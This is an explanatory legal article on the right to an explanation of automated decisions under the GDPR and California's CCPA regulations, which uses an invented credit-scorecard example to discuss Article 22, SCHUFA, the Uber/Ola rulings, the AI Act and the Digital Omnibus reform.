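# The right to an explanation of automated decisions under the GDPR and the California Consumer Privacy Act, and what it asks of interpretable models

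## The two laws and how a model decides about a person

In data protection law, a right to an explanation lets a person learn how software reached a decision about them. The issue comes up when a bank's website refuses a loan within seconds, or when a recruiting program rejects an application that no employee has opened. Two laws address it in nearly the same words. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR) dates from 2016 and has applied since May 2018. California's legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) in 2018, and voters amended it in 2020.

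Both laws contain the phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved", and neither defines it. A bank might hope to satisfy it with a paragraph on its website about the kinds of data it looks at, while an applicant the bank has refused might read it as a promise of the whole calculation. Most of the legal argument is about where the duty lies between these two readings, and following that argument requires a rough idea of what the calculation looks like.

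### From features to a decision

Most of the systems at issue are classifiers, models that assign each case to a category such as "grant" or "refuse". A classifier's inputs, called features, are recorded facts about a person, usually numbers such as income or a count of missed payments. The model combines the features into a single number, the score, and assigns the category depending on whether the score is above or below a threshold that somebody chose beforehand.

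This invented example uses a credit scorecard with four features. The applicant, Ines, earns €2,400 a month, owes €9,000, has missed one payment in the past two years and has been in her job for three years.

| Feature | Points | Ines | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | +1 per €100 | €2,400 | +24 |
| Existing debt | −1 per €500 | €9,000 | −18 |
| Missed payments, past two years | −10 each | 1 | −10 |
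| Years in current job | +2 per year | 3 | +6 |
| Score | | | 2 |

The bank grants a loan when the score is 10 or more. Ines has 2, so the bank refuses her, and she is 8 points short. As a formula, with income *I*, debt *D*, missed payments *M* and years in the job *Y*:

score = *I*/100 − *D*/500 − 10*M* + 2*Y*, and the bank grants the loan if score ≥ 10.

The points and the threshold usually have different origins. A lender can set the points by hand, but more often a learning algorithm sets them, by searching the records of past loans for the values that best separate borrowers who repaid from borrowers who did not. The threshold is a business choice. Raising it means fewer bad loans and also more refusals of people who would have repaid, and past data cannot tell a bank how much of one to accept for the other. A bank with a threshold of 0 would have lent to Ines on exactly the same score.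 So an account of her refusal that covers only the points leaves out half of the reason. (The two halves can even sit in different companies, with a credit bureau computing the score and a bank applying the threshold. Which of them has then made the decision is a question the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has had to answer.)

Ines's scorecard is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can follow its calculation from input to result. An opaque model, or black box, is one whose calculation is too complex to follow, or whose owner keeps it secret. A system that adds up the votes of a thousand decision trees could use the same four features as the scorecard and still be too complex for anyone to follow, including the bank's own staff. If the bank withheld the scorecard's points, the scorecard would be opaque to Ines but not to the bank. Disclosing the points would solve that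 problem, but disclosing the thousand trees would do very little to make their calculation easier to follow.

For complex models, developers often use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its result. Such a method might rerun the model on slightly altered copies of Ines's file and list the alterations that changed the score most. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model did, and a post-hoc explanation can fail to be. For example, it would be unfaithful if it reported that Ines's three years in the job had counted against her when the model had added 6 points for them.

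### The GDPR's provisions

The GDPR took much of its language on automated decisions from the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which it replaced. The Directive already gave people a right to know the logic involved in automated processing of their data, and it restricted decisions based on such processing alone. Each member state had to write its own national law under the Directive, whereas the GDPR applies directly in all of them.

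Under the GDPR, the data subject is the person whose data are processed, and the controller is whoever decides why and how to process them. California's terms are "consumer" and "business". The duties below all fall on the controller, which in the example is the bank.

The bank's duties to inform Ines begin when she fills in the application form. Because it is collecting data from her directly, Article 13(2)(f) requires it to tell her then that it uses automated decision-making, to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", and to explain the "significance and the envisaged consequences" of the processing for her. The bank will probably consult a credit bureau too. For data it gets from others, Article 14(2)(g) imposes the same duty in the same words, but gives the bank a reasonable period of at most one month to comply. The deadline is earlier if the bank uses the data to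 contact her or passes them on to someone else before then. Article 14 also has wider exceptions than Article 13. For instance, the bank need not inform her where doing so would take disproportionate effort or where a legal duty of professional secrecy covers the data.

Ines can ask the bank at any time whether it processes her data, and can obtain a copy of the data and, under Article 15(1)(h), the same meaningful information about the logic, the significance and the consequences. Under Article 12 the bank has one month to respond, and can take two more if requests are complex or numerous. It cannot normally charge her. If it considers the request "manifestly unfounded or excessive", it may ask for a fee or refuse, but it must then prove that the request meets that description. If it does not act on the request, it must tell her why within the month, and that she can complain to a regulator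 or go to court.

The three provisions have the same wording but apply at different times. A notice that Ines reads while filling in the form can only describe how the system works in general, because the refusal has not happened yet. A request under Article 15 can come after the refusal, which raises the question of whether she then gets the reasons for her own result or only the general description again. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi doubted in 2017 that the GDPR grants a right to reasons for individual decisions. Other scholars disagreed, and the Court of Justice ruled on what Article 15(1)(h) requires in 2025.

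The wording also leaves it unclear whether a controller must ever give information about the logic of a decision that falls outside Article 22. All three provisions refer to automated decision-making within the meaning of that article and require information about the logic "at least in those cases". "At least" suggests that the legislators did not want to rule out a wider duty, but they did not name any other case in which it would apply. For decisions outside Article 22, the controller must still answer an access request and hand over the personal data.

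Article 12(1) of the GDPR requires the controller to provide this information in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language". Handing over source code or a file of several million model weights is therefore hard to treat as compliance, since almost no data subject could understand it. The requirement also creates a tension that later case law has had to deal with, because a full description of a complex model is not concise.

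Article 22 regulates the decision itself. Paragraph 1 gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. How little human involvement it takes to make a decision "solely" automated is a matter of much dispute. Paragraph 2 lifts the restriction in three situations:

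- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the data subject;
- EU or national law authorises it, and that law lays down suitable safeguards of its own;
- the data subject has explicitly consented.

An online lender will usually rely on the contract or on consent. Paragraph 3 then requires it to provide safeguards that at least let Ines get a human at the bank to intervene, give her point of view, and contest the decision. An explanation is not among them, but it is hard to see how she could contest the refusal effectively without one. She would not know, for example, that the bank had a missed payment on file for her, or that the record was mistaken. Several arguments for a right to explanation start from this difficulty.

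The GDPR uses the word "explanation" in connection with automated decisions only once, in Recital 71. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law and set out its reasons. Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of the decisions that Article 22 restricts. It then adds two safeguards to those listed in Article 22(3): the person should receive specific information, and should be able to get "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment".

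A recital creates no duty by itself. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) gives the usual position, which is that recitals can influence how a court interprets a law but lack the force of the binding text. The Court of Justice held the same in Nilsson (1998), adding that nobody can rely on a preamble to depart from the provisions that follow it. The GDPR's wording reflects the difference, since controllers "shall" implement the safeguards in Article 22(3), while the processing "should" be subject to those in Recital 71. Ines could not win a case against the bank on the recital alone, but she could ask a court to read Article 15 or Article 22 in light of it. The main academic dispute is about how far such a reading can extend the meaning of those articles.

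### Who enforces the GDPR, and a pending reform

Enforcement is mostly national. Each member state has one or more independent supervisory authorities that handle complaints, investigate controllers and impose fines. Fines for breaching the rights described here can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The authorities also publish guidance. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, is a readable summary of Article 22 and its exceptions. A data subject can also sue the controller directly. National courts unsure what the GDPR means can ask the Court of Justice, whose answer binds them.

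Drivers for the ride-hailing platforms Uber and Ola went to court over their requests for their data and for information about how the platforms' systems matched, priced and rated them (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the companies to hand over specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated decision-making systems.

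Some of these provisions may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and several other digital laws. National governments agreed on a common position on 21 October 2026, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations between the institutions could not start until the European Parliament had settled its own position. Parliament was still debating the package in mid-November.

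If the Council of the EU's May 2026 draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), is a guide, the reform would leave the words about the logic involved in Articles 13, 14 and 15 unchanged. The draft moves the safeguards of Article 22(3) to paragraph 2 without adding an explanation to them. The changes that matter are elsewhere. Today, an equally effective human alternative can count against a controller who claims that an automated decision was necessary for a contract. Turki writes that under the amendments, such an alternative would no longer be enough by itself to show that automation was unnecessary. Controllers would also gain broader grounds for resisting access requests. The Commission's proposal targeted people who use access rights for purposes other than data protection, which could include a worker gathering evidence for an employment dispute. The Council's May draft is narrower and would require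 the controller to show an abusive intention.

### The California Consumer Privacy Act

The CCPA of 2018 had no rule on automated decisions. Proposition 24, a ballot measure that California's voters passed in November 2020, amended the act to address them and created a regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA). The amendments took effect on 1 January 2023, as Lisowski (2024) notes from the agency's published answers.

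Section 1798.185 of California's Civil Code requires the agency to issue regulations on two rights that people have when a business uses "automated decision-making technology", a right of access and a right to opt out. Consumer Watchdog's *Unseen Hand* (2023), a report by an advocacy group, quotes the clause in full. The regulations must require a business to include in its response to an access request "meaningful information about the logic involved in those decision-making processes" and a description of the likely outcome of the process for the consumer. The clause closely resembles Article 15(1)(h), which also pairs logic with consequences. It appears as subdivision (a)(16) in an early draft of the rules, which the CPPA wrote for discussion by its board, and as (a)(15) in a public comment of February 2025, in the file that the CPPA (2025) published.

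In the GDPR, the phrase appears in articles that bind controllers directly, so Ines could quote it to her bank. In California, it appears in Section 1798.185, which instructs a regulator to make rules. A Californian could not hold a business to it, and it gave consumers nothing they could use until the agency had made those rules. It still matters because under California law a regulation is valid only if it is consistent with the statute behind it. EPIC's *Comments to the CPPA on Proposed Regulations*, from a privacy advocacy group that wanted stronger rules, accordingly cites the clause as the agency's clear authority to regulate this technology.

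The rulemaking took more than two and a half years. According to the CPPA's record of it, *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology, and Insurance Regulations*, the agency first invited comments in February 2023. It held public sessions on draft rules in May 2024, opened the formal procedure that November, and published a modified text in May 2025. The board adopted the regulations on 24 July 2025, and the Office of Administrative Law, which must review state agencies' rules before they take effect, approved them on 22 September 2025. They have been in force since 1 January 2026 as part of the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisionmaking technology.

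## What counts as an automated decision

The right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" helps Ines only if her refusal is the kind of decision that the law covers. Article 22(1) of the GDPR requires three things: there must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. If the bank's website runs Ines's data through the bank's own scorecard and refuses her within seconds, hardly anyone would dispute that all three conditions are met. Disputes arise when a second company or a human takes part in the process.

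### When a score is already the decision

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit bureau involved. SCHUFA uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely a person is to repay a loan, and it passes these estimates to lenders and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but it invoked trade secrecy and would not tell her which facts it had used or how much weight it gave each one. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

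The data protection authority of the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and she took the authority to court. The administrative court in Wiesbaden then asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

The Court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The GDPR does not define "decision", but Article 22 also covers acts without legal effect that affect a person to a similar degree, and Recital 71 adds that a decision "may include a measure". The Court therefore read the word broadly enough to include calculating somebody's creditworthiness as a probability. It needed only one paragraph on automation, because everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. On the effects, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding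 that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The score therefore affected the applicant significantly, even though the bank made the refusal.

The Court also considered the narrower reading, on which the score is only preparation and the bank alone decides. OQ could not then get information about the logic behind the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not be making automated decisions. She could ask the bank, but it would generally not have the information, because it had received only the score. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that companies would use such arrangements to get around Article 22.

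Suppose a credit bureau computes Ines's score of 2 and the bank applies the threshold of 10. The bureau knows that one missed payment lowered her score by 10 points, but on the narrow reading it has no duty to explain that to her. The bank may have such a duty, but it can tell her only that her score is below the threshold.

The Court also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person concerned objects. A bureau whose scores count as decisions therefore needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). It usually cannot rely on the exception for contracts, because it has no contract with the people it scores. In OQ's case the exception at issue was authorisation by national law. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the German provision qualified, because it regulated the use of scores but not their production.

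The Court set no numerical threshold for "draws strongly", which is probably the least settled part of the ruling. The test also makes a credit bureau's legal position depend on what its customers do. A bureau might sell the same score to a bank that rejects everyone below 10 and to a credit union whose staff treat it as one factor among many. The score would then be an automated decision about the bank's applicants but probably not about the credit union's, and the bureau may not know how either lender uses it.

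### How much a human must do

A company can try to stay outside Article 22 by having an employee approve what the software proposes. The EU's data protection authorities wrote in their 2018 *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* that the human involvement has to be meaningful and cannot be a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

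In its 4 April 2023 rulings on the Uber and Ola drivers' cases, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether human review kept a decision from being automated. In one case, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts over alleged fraud that its software had helped to detect. Uber argued that employees in a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown that these employees had any real influence on the outcome, or made clear what qualifications or knowledge they had, so it considered their part little more than symbolic. It therefore held that the deactivations were automated decisions and that Uber had to give the drivers information about how it had reached them.

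The ruling put the burden of proof on Uber, which seems right, since a driver cannot find out what happens inside a company's risk team. The GDPR's accountability principle, in Article 5(2), also supports this. A controller that relies on human review should expect to have to produce records of it.

The Amsterdam judges looked at who did the review and what they were able to judge. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice looked at how often a low score led to a refusal. These approaches can give different answers. A lender's staff may be competent and conscientious and still refuse nearly everyone with a low score because the score is a good predictor. Under the Amsterdam standard, a human decided those cases, but under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the bureau had already made a decision before anyone at the lender reviewed the file.

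### Which effects are significant enough

Legal effects are fairly easy to recognise. Examples in the 2018 guidelines include ending a contract, refusing a housing benefit and denying someone entry to a country. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to identify. The factors in the guidelines are whether the decision could considerably affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, whether its impact is prolonged or permanent, and whether it could exclude or discriminate against people. The examples given include decisions about credit, employment, health services and education.

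The other Amsterdam cases depended largely on this condition. Drivers had asked about systems that sort and price work throughout the day. The Court of Appeal found that some of these systems affected drivers significantly because they influence what a driver earns, even though one could argue that no single ride matters much. It ordered Uber to give meaningful information about the systems that match drivers with passengers and set fares in advance, and Ola to do the same for the "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles it used in allocating rides. Small automated choices can therefore meet the threshold together even if none of them would clearly meet it alone.

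### California's definition

California's regulations concern automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT). They define it as technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decisionmaking, or to substantially replace it. A business substantially replaces human decisionmaking when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. Unlike the GDPR, the regulations then set out in their own text what counts as involvement. The human reviewer must:

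- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, together with any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If a reviewer fails to meet any one of these conditions, the technology counts as ADMT. These conditions closely resemble the European guidelines, and a review team like the one in the Uber case might well have failed the requirement to know how to use the output.

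The duties attached to ADMT apply only when a business uses it for a "significant decision", meaning one that results in the provision or denial of financial or lending services, housing, education enrolment or opportunities, employment or independent contracting opportunities or compensation, or healthcare services. Employment includes hiring, pay, promotion, suspension and dismissal. Because this list is closed, a Californian cannot argue, as the drivers did in Amsterdam, that some other kind of decision is just as serious. The regulations also state that advertising to a consumer is not a significant decision.

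Earlier drafts were much broader. The draft that the CPPA's board discussed in December 2023 included technology that merely facilitated a human decision. By November 2024, when the formal procedure opened, the definition covered technology that executed a decision, replaced human decisionmaking or "substantially facilitated" it, for example by producing a score that a human reviewer used as a primary factor in a decision. That wording would have covered scoring very similar to that in SCHUFA.

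After objections from business groups, state legislators and the governor, the modified text of May 2025 removed facilitation from the definition. As a result, an outside bureau's score that a competent human treats as the main factor can be an automated decision in the EU but falls outside the California rules. The modified text also took insurance, criminal justice and essential goods such as groceries and fuel off the list of significant decisions. It dropped from the ADMT rules the separate duties for training the technology and for extensive profiling, which would have covered workplaces, public places and behavioural advertising.

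### Four cases under both tests

| Case | Article 22 GDPR | California's ADMT rules |
|---|---|---|
| A website refuses a loan automatically | Covered | Lending is on the list, but an exemption in the CCPA usually applies |
| A clerk almost always follows the score | Covered if the review is a formality, or if an outside bureau's score largely determines the result | Not covered if the clerk meets all three conditions; the lending exemption usually applies anyway |
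| A recruiter reads a language model's ranking, then interviews | Probably covered for applicants nobody looked at, probably not for those interviewed | Much the same, but depends on whether the recruiter can interpret the ranking |
| A person sees a targeted advertisement | Usually not covered | Excluded |

Ines's automatic refusal clearly counts as an automated decision under the GDPR because it matches the example in Recital 71. The bank may still automate the decision if it can rely on the contract exception or her explicit consent, but it must then give her the safeguards and the information about the logic involved.

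The CCPA exempts personal information that financial institutions handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, and much of what credit bureaus do under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. A Californian in Ines's position would therefore usually have to rely on federal credit law, which separately requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal. Lending decisions that use data outside those exemptions can still come under the ADMT rules.

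Suppose a clerk receives 100 applications with scores below 10 and refuses 97 of them. The refusal rate alone does not prove that the review was a token gesture, because a careful clerk with a good scorecard might refuse just as many. Better evidence would be how long the clerk spent on each file, whether the file contained anything besides the score, and why the clerk approved the other three. If the clerk had ten seconds per file and needed a manager's permission to depart from the score, a court would probably find that the decisions were solely automated.

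If the score came from an outside bureau, Ines would have another argument. The lender almost always refuses applicants with low scores, which is the pattern the Court relied on in SCHUFA, so the bureau's calculation may itself be the decision even if the clerk reviews conscientiously. It is less certain that this reasoning covers a score the bank computes itself. The Court was worried about a gap in protection when three parties are involved and the one dealing with the applicant doesn't have the information, but a bank with its own scorecard does have it. On the other hand, the Court's broad definition of "decision" is not limited to outside suppliers, and a national court could apply it to a bank's scoring department.

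California's test ignores the 97 altogether. It asks what the clerk knew, reviewed and had the power to do.

In hiring, whether a decision was automated can depend on the applicant. Suppose 200 people apply for a job, a language model ranks their applications, and the recruiter reads the top 15 and interviews eight. A human made the decisions about those eight, and probably about the other seven whose applications the recruiter read. Nobody opened the remaining 185. The recruiter chose to stop at 15, but that choice set a cut-off, like the bank's decision to set its threshold at 10, and involved no judgment about any particular person below it. Recital 71 also gives online recruiting "without any human intervention" as an example, and the rejection of those 185 seems to fit it.

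Under the California rules the 185 applicants are also the clearest case, because the recruiter did not review any other information about them. The requirement to know how to interpret the output could extend coverage to some of the applicants the recruiter did read about. A language model can rank one applicant fourth and another fortieth without reliably indicating why, and a recruiter who defers to that ranking without knowing what it reflects may not meet the requirement. A recruiter who reads the applications and forms an independent view is much more likely to meet it.

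Under the 2018 guidelines, most targeted advertising affects people too slightly for Article 22 to apply. The guidelines give the example of an advertisement for a mainstream online fashion shop, aimed at women in a certain age range in the Brussels region. Article 22 may apply, however, where the targeting is intrusive or exploits a known vulnerability, as when a person in financial difficulty keeps seeing offers of high-interest loans. California's ADMT rules exclude advertising without making this distinction, so they do not require advertisers to explain an advertisement. Consumers may still have other rights under the CCPA, including a right to opt out of the sale or sharing of their data.

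### EU rights that reach further

Two other EU laws give people a right to an explanation even where a human took a real part in the decision.

For consumer loans, Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive applies whenever a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, a much lower bar than the GDPR's "solely". Consumers can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their point of view and ask for a review of the assessment and the decision. The directive's rules apply from 20 November 2026, through national laws that member states had to adopt a year earlier.

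This largely solves Ines's problem with the clerk, since it no longer matters whether the clerk's review was real. The directive does not cover mortgages or, in general, loans above €100,000. The duty falls on the lender, so a lender that buys its scores will have to get enough information from the bureau to explain them.

The other right is in Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. It applies when an organisation makes a decision based on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the act, except systems for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems that assess creditworthiness or filter job applications. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role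 in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human makes the final choice, so it could also help applicants whom a recruiter interviewed and rejected. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

Article 86 does not cover every scoring system, because the AI Act applies only to AI systems and its recitals exclude software that follows rules defined solely by people. If the bank's staff set the points on Ines's scorecard by hand, Article 86 would most likely not apply. If a learning algorithm set them, whether it applies is more open to argument. It is odd that the right could depend on how the bank arrived at four numbers, when the calculation behind her refusal is the same either way.

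The starting date of Article 86 is also less clear than it was. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June 2026 the Council gave final approval to separate amendments to the AI Act that postponed deadlines for high-risk systems (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, dates their entry into force to July. The Council's compromise text set the new date for Annex III systems at 2 December 2027, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*.

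The Commission's draft delayed the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and the main obligations for high-risk systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so if the adopted text follows that draft, the right to an explanation has formally applied since August 2026. A bank could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so the right covers no systems before December 2027. That argument has some force, because the wording of Article 86 depends on the classification. Someone refused a loan before then would do better to rely on the Consumer Credit Directive or the GDPR.

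### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The Commission's Digital Omnibus of November 2025 would have amended Article 22. The article now opens with the person's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. The Commission's version instead opened by stating that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the three existing exceptions applied. Because it allowed these decisions only in those cases, it was still a prohibition with exceptions, which is how the Court had already interpreted the present article in SCHUFA.

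The change to the contract exception mattered more. A solely automated decision would have counted as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". Under the accompanying recital, a controller with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive. An online bank could have used the exception much more easily, because it would no longer have had to explain why its staff could not handle applications like Ines's.

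The Commission also proposed to exempt some controllers from part of the notice they must give when they collect data. The exemption would not have covered controllers that make automated decisions within Article 22(1), so what counts as one would still have mattered for Article 13.

In February 2026 the amendment to Article 22 appeared to have been abandoned. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft of 20 February for the member states' negotiators, deleted the amendment and its recital. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomed the deletion and urged governments to reject any attempt to reopen the article.

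The governments reopened the issue within two months. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, the presidency reinstated an amendment at the request of several delegations. This version kept the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, the prohibition and the existing wording of the three exceptions. The point about contracts moved to Recital 38, which would state that an automated decision can count as necessary for a contract even if a human could also make it.

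Moving the point into a recital weakens it, though it is hard to say by how much. Courts have to interpret the word "necessary", and they would naturally look to a recital written to explain it. But the Court of Justice has read contractual necessity strictly elsewhere in the GDPR. In Meta Platforms (2023), it required processing to be objectively indispensable to the contract, with no workable and less intrusive alternative. A court that wanted to preserve that standard would have to reconcile it with the new recital.

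The Commission's proposal and the April compromise both kept the three conditions that decide whether Article 22 applies. Under either version, SCHUFA and the Amsterdam rulings on token review would remain relevant, and the dispute would shift towards whether a covered decision falls under an exception.

In Parliament, the civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June 2026 that largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on automated decision-making, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Most criticism of the Council's agreement of 21 October concerned a different clause, which would make it easier to process personal data for AI. The Austrian privacy group noyb attacked that clause in *AI* (2026) as a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Parliament expects to settle its position in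 February 2027, Cornelißen reports. As of December 2026, the amendment to Article 22 is still a proposal, and the 2016 wording remains the law.

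## The dispute over whether the GDPR grants a right to an explanation

If the bank refused Ines through an automated decision, it owes her "meaningful information about the logic involved". For nine years lawyers disagreed about whether this means the reasons for refusing her or only a general description of how the bank scores applicants.

### Where the phrase came from

Goodman and Flaxman (2016) popularized the phrase "right to explanation" in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, a short paper for machine learning researchers. They wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right for users to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about them. They spent only a few sentences on the legal basis. Selbst and Powles (2017) pointed out in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* that the paper's original version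 relied on Recital 71, while a later one dropped the recital and drew the right from Articles 13 and 14. The later version still did not discuss the identical wording in Article 15, on which the Court of Justice eventually ruled.

Borrowing from Jenna Burrell's work on opaque algorithms, they listed three obstacles to explaining a decision: companies keep their systems secret, most people lack the technical knowledge to understand them, and machine learning does not work the way people reason. They thought the GDPR's notices would help with secrecy and its plain-language rule would help with the lack of technical knowledge. The mismatch with human reasoning depends on which model a developer chooses. At a minimum, they argued, an explanation should show how the features relate to the prediction, so that a person could find out which features matter most, or whether belonging to a minority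 makes a loan less likely. Ines's bank could do most of this by publishing its four point values, but a lender with a neural network would find it much harder.

*Wired* and other outlets reported the claim within weeks. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues cited the UK's data protection regulator and a House of Commons committee among those who had repeated it.

### Two distinctions

Wachter and colleagues thought the claim ran several things together, and they introduced two distinctions to separate them.

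A bank could explain how its system works in general, meaning the kinds of data it uses, the criteria or decision tree it applies, its purpose and its likely effects. Or it could explain a specific decision, meaning which data counted in one person's case, how much weight each item had, and which group of similar people the system compared that person with.

The second distinction concerns timing. An *ex ante* explanation comes before the decision, so it can only be about the system. An *ex post* explanation comes after the decision, when a bank could explain either the system or that specific decision.

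On the application form, the bank could tell Ines that software will score her income, debts, payment record and time in her job, and that the score determines whether she gets the loan. After the refusal, it could repeat this, or it could tell her that she scored 2 against a threshold of 10 and that the missed payment lowered her score by 10 points. Wachter and colleagues argued that the GDPR entitles her to the general description both before and after the decision, but not to the reasons for her refusal. They called this entitlement a "right to be informed". They considered the lack of a right to the reasons a serious gap and urged legislators to add one to Article 22(3).

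Selbst and Powles replied that a right to an account of how the system works is already a right to an explanation. They predicted that the first company sued would cite the title of the 2017 article, which denies that the right exists, to weaken a duty that the article accepts.

They also disputed the distinction between system and decision on technical grounds. A trained model generally gives the same output for the same input, and it has no special rules or weights for a single case. Someone with a complete account of the model and the person's data can therefore work out the individual result.

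This is clearly right for the scorecard, since anyone who has the formula, the threshold and the four facts about Ines can predict the refusal. Wachter and colleagues had conceded as much for simple linear models that a provider discloses in full. But neither side thinks that the GDPR requires full disclosure, and when disclosure is partial, explaining the system is still different from explaining a decision. If a bank names the four features but withholds the points, Ines knows something about the system and almost nothing about why it refused her. Selbst and Powles answered that a bare list of features might help her spot an error but "is not much of an explanation". So the two sides mostly disagree about how much a provider must disclose for the information to be "meaningful".

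A complete account of a system with a thousand decision trees would be possible, but it would be useless to the person affected by its decision. Selbst and Powles accepted that developers often cannot explain such systems, either as a whole or for a single decision. They concluded that if the law requires an explanation that a technology cannot provide, nobody can lawfully use that technology for these decisions.

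### The word missing from Article 22

Wachter and colleagues first pointed out that the safeguards listed in Article 22(3) do not include an explanation, and that Recital 71, which does include one, is not binding. They did not think a court could use the recital to fill the gap, because they considered the list unambiguous. They added that authorities can fine companies for breaching these rights, and that fining anyone for neglecting a duty that no article states would violate the rule of law.

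The list only sets a minimum within a broader duty to take "suitable measures", and "suitable" is a very broad term. The argument about fines would probably also rule out fines that authorities already impose under GDPR standards as vague as "fair" and "appropriate". A court could also order the bank to give Ines its reasons without fining it.

Mendoza and Bygrave replied more directly in their 2017 chapter *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*. They suggested that the right to contest a decision may itself imply a right to an explanation afterwards, since it is of little use without one. Wachter and colleagues named this as one of the two most plausible ways for courts to create the right later. But they noted that a right to contest can be narrower. Under the UK's Data Protection Act 1998, a person could only demand a new decision, without any means of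 judging the old one. That would do little for Ines if the bank had wrongly recorded a missed payment, because running the same scorecard on the same file would lead to another refusal.

In *The Right to Explanation, Explained* (2019), the American law professor Margot Kaminski considered how companies and regulators would behave in practice. Recitals and official guidelines aren't binding, but they show how the authorities read the law and what they are likely to enforce, so a company that wants to avoid an investigation has good reason to follow them. This suggests that the lawyers for Ines's bank would be unwise to dismiss the recital, though it doesn't prove that a court would grant her an explanation.

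### What the drafts show

The drafting history gives Wachter and colleagues some of their best evidence. The Commission's 2012 proposal contained no right to an explanation. In November 2013 the European Parliament's civil liberties committee proposed one in the binding text of Article 20, which later became Article 22. It would have given people a right to "human assessment" and an explanation of the decision "reached after such assessment". In its December 2014 draft, the Council moved the explanation from the article to a recital. The final 2016 text also put it in a recital. Wachter and colleagues inferred that the legislators had deliberately made the explanation non-binding.

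The drafting history is good evidence that the legislators decided against an express right to an explanation in Article 22. It is weaker evidence about Article 15, which has its own wording about the logic involved. The negotiators met in private, so their motives are partly guesswork, and they presumably had some purpose in keeping the explanation in Recital 71.

In Parliament's draft, "such assessment" refers to the human assessment, so Ines would have received reasons for the decision a person at the bank made on review, not an explanation of the software's refusal. Recital 71 kept the phrase but replaced "human assessment" with "human intervention", so it is no longer clear which assessment it means. Even if the recital were binding, a bank could argue that it only had to explain the outcome of the human review.

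Selbst and Powles agreed that Article 22 alone does not establish a right to an explanation. They located the right in Articles 13 to 15 and treated Article 22 and Recital 71 as support.

### Notices before, access requests after

Wachter and colleagues object to Articles 13 and 14 as a basis for a right to explanation because the notices they require come before any decision. This seems correct for Article 13. It is less clear for Article 14, as Wachter and colleagues acknowledged, because that article allows up to a month to send the notice, and a website that refuses loans within seconds could easily send it after the refusal.

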